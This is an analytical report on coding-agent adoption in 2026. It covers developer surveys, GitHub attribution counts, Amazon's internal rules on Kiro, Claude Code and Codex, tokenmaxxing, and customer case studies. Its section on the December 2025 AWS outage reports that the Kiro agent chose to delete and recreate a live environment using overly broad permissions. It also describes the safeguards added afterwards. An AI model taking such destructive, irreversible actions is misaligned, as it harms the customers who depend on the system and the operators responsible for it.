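JetBrains makes code editors and its own coding agent, Junie. From May to July 2026 it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers around the world about the tools they use at work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives these results:

| Tool | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
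| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | Not given | 9% |

Claude Code was also the main tool for 31% of developers, or about four in five of its users. Its share was higher in the United States, at 47%. Cursor's share fell most in China, from 28% to 16%.

JetBrains competes with these products but also connects several of them to its editors, so it has reasons to favour both its own tools and its competitors'. It adjusted the results for familiarity with its own products because its customers are more likely to answer its surveys. Its own tools ranked behind four competitors, which makes a serious bias in its favour less likely.

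The comparison with January is less certain because those figures come from a separate survey with different weighting, which JetBrains (2026) described in its April report. The different method could explain part of Cursor's six-point fall, but it is unlikely to explain Codex's fivefold rise.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a different ranking from JetBrains when it surveyed 1,100 people in late April. For work with a single agent, 65% used GitHub Copilot and 50% used Claude Code (Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026)). The margin of error for a sample that size is only about three percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The two companies must have reached different people or asked sufficiently different questions.

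The two surveys also differ on daily use. JetBrains found that 68% of professional developers used agents every day, while Stack Overflow found 40%. JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another" and asked slightly later. Some respondents may also count Copilot's suggestions as an agent while others don't.

Company size probably explains some of the disagreement about Copilot. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* summarises a 2026 survey by the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. In that survey, 56% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, while 75% of those at small start-ups used Claude Code. COR Summit attributes the split to slow purchasing, existing GitHub contracts and IT departments' preference for Microsoft. A survey that reaches more people at large companies will therefore tend to rank Copilot higher.

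The venture capital firm a16z also found Microsoft ahead among the world's 2,000 largest public companies, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. That result covers business AI applications in general, including Microsoft's office assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. It still illustrates that start-ups and large companies can buy very differently, and Amazon and OpenAI aim Codex on Bedrock mainly at large companies.

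Stack Overflow's bigger annual survey can't show whether use of AI tools rose between 2025 and 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains that Stack Overflow changed the question in 2026 and stopped asking respondents whether they were professional developers. The survey's respondents also aren't a random sample.

### Agents' work on public GitHub

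Some agents mark the code they submit to GitHub, so outsiders can count it. The research firm Amplifying attributed 225.8 million public contributions to particular agents by 1 December 2026, 83% of them to Claude Code (*State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026)).

That percentage greatly overstates Claude Code's lead over Codex. Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests but some other agents in commits, which are single saved changes, and one pull request can contain twenty commits. Codex's work is also often unmarked, so an outsider can't tell it from a person's.

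Amplifying (2026) also shows how much the choice of measure matters. It found no contributions marked as Codex's among 600 recent public pull requests in June, but it put Codex's share of demand on npm, a service from which developers download software packages, at 39.8%. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since a build server that reinstalls Codex every night can look like many new users.

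In a separate sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests, Amplifying found an agent's mark on 21% and Claude Code's on 19.4%. These are minimums for agents' share of public work. They are weak evidence of agent use at banks or drug companies, which keep most of their code in private repositories.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

Claude Code was well ahead of Codex among professional developers in mid-2026. JetBrains' survey is the best evidence because it is large and asks about the agents themselves. It puts Claude Code at 39% and Codex at 16%. The GitHub counts also show Claude Code ahead but are too uneven to add much evidence. Ramp's customer data put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by only about four points, and they cover all of the companies' products, not just coding agents.

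JetBrains ranked Copilot second, with about half Claude Code's share, while Stack Overflow ranked it first. Copilot is probably still common in large companies and much less common in start-ups. Cursor came fourth in JetBrains' survey, behind Codex, though it had been far ahead of Codex in January.

Codex's position at the end of 2026 is harder to judge. JetBrains finished its survey in July, just as GPT-5.6 arrived and OpenAI's counts began rising quickly. The tracking service TickerTrends, which 虎嗅 cited, estimated that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August and Claude Code by 5.2%. Starting from JetBrains' shares, Codex would need about six months at those rates to catch up. The calculation mixes two different measures and assumes that neither rate changes, but it shows how Claude Code, starting with 39% to Codex's 16%, could stay ahead for several months even while Codex grows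 much faster.

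## Reports from companies using the agents

Reports from individual companies cover things that surveys and spending totals miss, such as why an employer chose an agent, what rules it set and what went wrong. No company appears to have published measured results from Codex on Bedrock. Amazon is the best-documented user because journalists have obtained many of its internal messages, but it also sells the service.

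### What a single case can establish

A single case of an agent deleting a live system is enough to show that this can happen and that companies have to guard against it, but not how often it happens or whether people make the same mistake as often without an agent.

Sellers' case studies can also mislead because the seller picks which customers to feature. Suppose 200 customers try an agent that saves no time on average. Some will still finish work faster than before, perhaps because they had easier projects or hired better people that year. If the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the three best customers will typically report gains of about 33% to 41%, and the seller can publish accurate case studies of those three alone.

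Amazon's accounts of its own staff's work are hard to judge for similar reasons. Alison Kay, who runs AWS in the UK and Ireland, told a London conference how engineers had used Kiro to rebuild the software that runs models on Bedrock, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. She said that two years earlier she would have expected the job to take 40 engineers 12 months, but this was her estimate rather than a comparison with a team working without AI.

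In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI. Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, began her career as a software developer, so colleagues who have never programmed may not be able to do the same. The line count also doesn't show whether the programs are useful, and a clumsy program can be longer than a good one.

Press reports tend to lean the other way, since an outage or a staff revolt is news and an uneventful week isn't.

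### How Amazon's rules for its own engineers changed

In October 2025, after an assessment of roughly six months, Amazon marked Codex "Do Not Use" in its internal guidance, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*. It gave its engineers access to Codex about seven months later. Amazon also briefly marked Claude Code "Do Not Use", but withdrew the label after a reporter asked about it.

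In November, two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell of the retail business, set a broader policy in a memo to staff. They named Kiro as Amazon's recommended tool and wrote that "we do not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". Engineers could keep using the tools Amazon already supported. The executives also asked staff to help improve Kiro, which Amazon had released more widely the week before. The policy therefore gave Amazon a large group of testers for a product it was selling.

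Many Amazon engineers wanted Claude Code instead, but the company's internal rules required teams to get formal approval before using it for production code (code that runs in live products). In February, TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that about 1,500 employees had backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt Claude Code formally. Forum threads attract people who already have a complaint, so the number is evidence of strong demand but not of what most Amazon engineers thought.

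Employees also objected on commercial grounds, since Amazon sold access to Claude Code through Bedrock while restricting its use at work. One employee warned that customers would wonder why they should trust a tool that Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff, according to Tangermann in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

Amazon changed the policy in May 2026. Jim Haughwout, the vice president responsible for its software-building tools, told staff that they could now use Claude Code through Bedrock. Codex was due to follow on 12 May, also through Bedrock, about three weeks before its general release to customers on 1 June.

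The move to Bedrock probably partly explains why Amazon changed its policy on Codex. When Amazon banned the agent in October 2025, Microsoft's exclusive rights still prevented AWS from running OpenAI's leading models, so Amazon's code would have gone to another company's servers. By May, AWS could process the code on its own servers. But this doesn't explain the restrictions on Claude Code, which AWS was already promoting to Bedrock customers in February. Pressure from staff and Amazon's interest in selling both agents probably mattered too.

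Amazon's choice is weak evidence of how much paperwork Bedrock would save other companies. Amazon owns the cloud, so it didn't have to approve a new one or use up a spending commitment.

In its re:Invent announcement on 1 December, OpenAI reported that AWS engineering teams use Codex to build internal tools and to keep code changes moving through review. OpenAI didn't give the number of teams, the amount of code or any measure of time saved.

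### What Amazon's 83% figure for Kiro counts

When Amazon opened the other agents to staff, a spokesperson told Business Insider that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of the company's engineers used it. In February, Amazon had put the share at roughly 70%, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. The February figure counted anyone who had used Kiro at least once in January.

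Amazon had recommended Kiro for six months and restricted its main competitors, so for many people it was the easiest agent to get. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show that engineers prefer Kiro. It also predates general access to Claude Code and Codex, so it doesn't reflect what engineers chose after those agents became available.

It is also unclear how heavily those engineers used Kiro, and many of them may have used Claude Code too. If 83 of every 100 engineers used Kiro, 60 could still have used Claude Code, with at least 43 using both.

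Amazon doesn't appear to have published a later figure. A figure from the end of 2026 would be more useful, especially if it gave each agent's share of the code that engineers released.

### Usage targets and "tokenmaxxing"

A company target may also have raised Amazon's usage figures. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

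Some employees responded by creating pointless work for AI, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes an internal tool called MeshClaw, which lets staff build agents that connect to workplace software. Employees said colleagues were using it to automate unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. Fortune (2026) reports that usage wasn't supposed to affect performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers watched it anyway. These accounts are anonymous and don't give the share of Amazon's AI use that was pointless.

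A leaderboard called KiroRank made the problem worse. It scored employees by their AI activity on Kiro, and some ran meaningless tasks to raise their rank, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Amazon shut it down on 29 May. A spokesperson said a group of employees had created it informally and that Amazon never meant it to encourage AI use for its own sake. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

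Meta had taken down a similar leaderboard by 12 May, after The Information reported on it, according to Fortune. Meta's roughly 85,000 workers had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Much of that total may have been repeated text, even when the work was real.

Any company that pays by the token should be wary of such rankings. Suppose each of 500 developers runs one unnecessary session a day, about as long as the forty-request logging job. With GPT-6.2 Astra on Bedrock and caching working well, the company would waste about $31,000 a month.

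Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which measure AI-assisted code that reaches users. This measure is harder to inflate, though a team could still do so by splitting one change into several small releases. In October, Amazon told engineers that using more AI doesn't make them more productive (Moore, 2026, *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*). It has also revised its role guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*).

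The Kiro team has had similar trouble with other measures. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, the team's head of engineering, and advised managers not to rely on line counts or pull requests, which people can inflate. Better signs of trouble are rollbacks, when a team has to undo a release, and repeated prompts, when a developer has to ask an agent again.

### What named customers said they were doing

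OpenAI's announcements name several organisations that use or are considering its models on AWS. Their statements range from early interest to daily use, and only some concern Codex.

| Organisation | What it was doing | Product | Relevance to Codex on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS engineering teams | Building internal tools and moving code through review | Codex | In use, but no results |
| New Jersey's innovation office | Giving engineers set-up instructions | Codex on Bedrock | Ready for use, but no user count |
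| Autodesk | Evaluating | OpenAI models and Codex on Bedrock | A trial |
| Amgen | Exploring, with plans to expand | OpenAI models on AWS | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | Testing its own security | OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock | None stated |

The design software company Autodesk and the drug company Amgen supplied statements for OpenAI's general-availability announcement in June. Autodesk said its teams were "evaluating" how the models and development tools could speed up their work. Companies often evaluate products they don't buy, so the statement isn't evidence that Autodesk has adopted them.

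In its statement, Amgen praises GPT-5.5 for work in which scientific accuracy matters and calls AWS an important new path to "explore and scale" the models, but it doesn't mention Codex. Amgen's researchers could use the models this way through an internal application for reading scientific papers, without any of the company's programmers using a coding agent.

The New Jersey guide is less prominent than these endorsements but is better evidence of practical use, because someone had to get Codex working, choose preferred settings and write down how to fix common errors. Engineers need an AWS account to follow the guide, and they must complete the state's cybersecurity training to get one.

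New Jersey also put quality ahead of cost in its settings. It uses GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, above the medium level that AWS recommended as a starting point.

The same guide also covers Codex on Azure and links to instructions for Claude Code, so the office hasn't committed to one supplier. It doesn't give the number of engineers using Codex.

### JPMorgan Chase and OpenAI's cyber models

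The security team at JPMorgan Chase, the most prominent company in OpenAI's December announcement, uses OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock for red teaming and penetration testing, according to Newsroom America. In both, authorised people attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. The bank hopes to move faster from spotting a possible weakness to evaluating a response. The cyber models are a separate product from Codex, and OpenAI didn't report whether the bank's programmers use Codex.

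The models belong to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work. Daybreak Red gives approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, while Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Customers can use the models to find exploitable flaws and test their defences. OpenAI plans to add GPT-6.2 Cyber to Bedrock and promises it will give better results with fewer tokens.

Daybreak is easy to confuse with Codex because OpenAI described it in June as a combination of cyber models and Codex Security, a set of tools for checking code and fixing weaknesses. The December offer on Bedrock covers the models, which a bank can call from its own security software without installing Codex.

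Access to the strongest models is restricted because a tool that finds weaknesses can also help attackers. For example, US government customers must enrol and get approval before using GPT-5.6 Cyber in GovCloud, according to AiSeek. They don't have to share data with OpenAI, and their data isn't used for training.

AWS and OpenAI are promoting these models while security teams face far more vulnerabilities than before. Mzekandaba reported that Garman said at re:Invent that the technology industry logged 18,000 new vulnerabilities in all of 2020 and now logs about that many each month.

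The $25 million in AWS credits that OpenAI is funding apply only to Daybreak models, so companies are unlikely to be able to use them for ordinary coding sessions. The credits would cover at most 500 customers at $50,000 each, and they expire on 31 March 2027.

Two other companies described using Daybreak with AWS Continuum, the service that ranks and tests security weaknesses. Jacob Brackett, head of platform security at the software company Notion, said the combination helped his team identify the most serious flaws and merge fixes quickly. Evan McHenry, chief information security officer at the brokerage Robinhood, said a separate review by Daybreak improved Continuum's fixes "in our evaluations". Neither gave figures, and McHenry was describing evaluations, so Robinhood may not rely on Daybreak for live systems.

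More case studies are likely to follow, because AWS and OpenAI now send joint teams of engineers to work inside customers' AWS accounts. A company that only installs Codex from the instructions may get worse results than one with such a team, so it is worth checking whether a successful customer had one.

### Measured results with other agents

The most specific result on Bedrock comes from the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which gave Claude Code to all 2,000 of its engineers. Projects that used to take two weeks now take less than one, according to *GoDaddy Cuts Sprint Times in Half With Claude Code Across 2,000 Developers*, a summary of an AWS case study. GoDaddy routes requests through its own platform, GoCode, and uses another Amazon service to detect and block personal data before it reaches the model.

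GoDaddy's case shows that a large company can offer a coding agent through Bedrock with its own controls. The time saving is less certain because GoDaddy may have made its projects smaller or changed its planning at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those effects from the agent's. AWS also chose to publish this customer's results, so they may not be typical.

The closest thing to a measured result for Codex on Bedrock is apexethdev's complaint about cache-write charges, which arose from real coding work.

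Some companies have also cut back on an agent after using it, though none of the known cases involves Codex on Bedrock. In May 2026, Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in its Experiences and Devices division, citing cost, and moved the engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line program. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it pays outside suppliers less and gains more testers when its staff use Copilot. The switch is therefore weak evidence that Copilot is better value for anyone else.

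Uber had used up its annual budget for Claude Code by April. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company hadn't found a clear relationship between spending more on AI and delivering successful products. That could mean the agents didn't help much, or that Uber couldn't measure their effect. New features often fail for reasons unrelated to programming, such as a lack of customer interest.

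### The December 2025 outage at AWS

The best-known workplace incident involving one of these agents was a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on AWS. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person to approve the change, though they normally would.

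Amazon blamed "user error" and said a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader access than expected. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 Regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish error rates.

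The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and its excessive permissions allowed it to. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but might well have tried a smaller repair first. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon didn't say whether Kiro did so in this case, or whether the engineer read and approved the plan.

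Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more sharply about a second incident. Employees said this earlier disruption involved Amazon Q Developer, Kiro's predecessor. Amazon initially told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the event occurred in an internal system or another part of the company.

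After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. Peer review, which requires a second engineer to approve a change, would probably have stopped this deletion if the reviewer had seen the plan beforehand.

Companies that use Codex on Bedrock face the same kind of risk if a developer starts it with an AWS profile that can delete production systems. The main protections are a narrow role for the agent and an approval step outside the agent.

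### Outages in Amazon's retail business

Amazon's retail business has had a broader problem with AI-assisted changes. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" that affected many systems at once, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the common features of the incidents and said best practices and safeguards for some new uses of AI were "not yet fully established".

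In the same month, Amazon's website and shopping app had been down for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases or check prices. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software release. It isn't clear from the briefing note which incidents involved AI, so the outage isn't a known failure of a coding agent.

Job cuts may also have contributed. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and several engineers said this had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputed that explanation and described the meeting as a normal part of its weekly reviews.

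Treadwell responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. This rule is separate from AWS's peer-review rule, which covers access to production systems and isn't limited to AI. The retail rule gives experienced engineers a chance to catch mistakes, but it also gives them more to review as agents produce more code.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

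Kam told Doerrfeld that one engineer on the Kiro team may run as many as 50 agents at once. If each agent opened two pull requests a day and a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours a day. The Kiro team therefore also uses agents to review and fix code, and its engineers spend more time dividing up the work and agreeing on shared rules before the agents start. Kam said that without that planning, an agent may produce something that suits its own task but causes problems for everyone else.

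The team takes more care with changes that would be harder to undo. An optional add-on for Kiro is easy to remove, so the team can release it quickly. It examines changes to how Kiro remembers information between sessions more closely, because users come to rely on that memory. The same test could help a company decide which of Codex's changes need a senior reviewer.

Testing can also become a bottleneck. Moritz Plassnig, chief executive of the software-delivery company CloudBees, said most companies' test systems couldn't cope with 10 or 100 times as much code (Gayton, 2026, *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*). Agents add to the load by running tests repeatedly as they work. Plassnig expects companies to run only the tests relevant to each change and to stop requiring a person to read every line.

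CloudBees sells software that selects which tests to run, so it would benefit from that shift. Skipping tests is risky because a change to one part of a program can break a part that seems unrelated. A bank might accept that risk for an internal dashboard but not for its payment system.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their own coding

Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's October securities filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, October 2026).

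Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress that month, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company attributed the unusually strong results of its newest model to more computing power and organisational investment.

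Anthropic counted code, while Google DeepMind measured how quickly its models improved. A large rise in code can have a modest effect on a project if most of the time goes on other work. For example, if a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code, and agents write the code 45 times faster, the writing takes less than a day but the project still takes about 71 days. Extra testing and review would reduce the saving further.

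Anthropic's estimates suggest a similar gap between writing code and doing the whole job. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That was up from less than 1% in February, but far below Claude's share of the code. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than a count of code changes.

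Both companies sell coding models, which gives Anthropic an obvious interest in reporting a large gain. Google DeepMind has less commercial reason to report no speed-up, though it may want to reassure people who worry about AI that improves itself. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He may have been describing progress since the October analysis, or using a looser standard for what counts as a speed-up.
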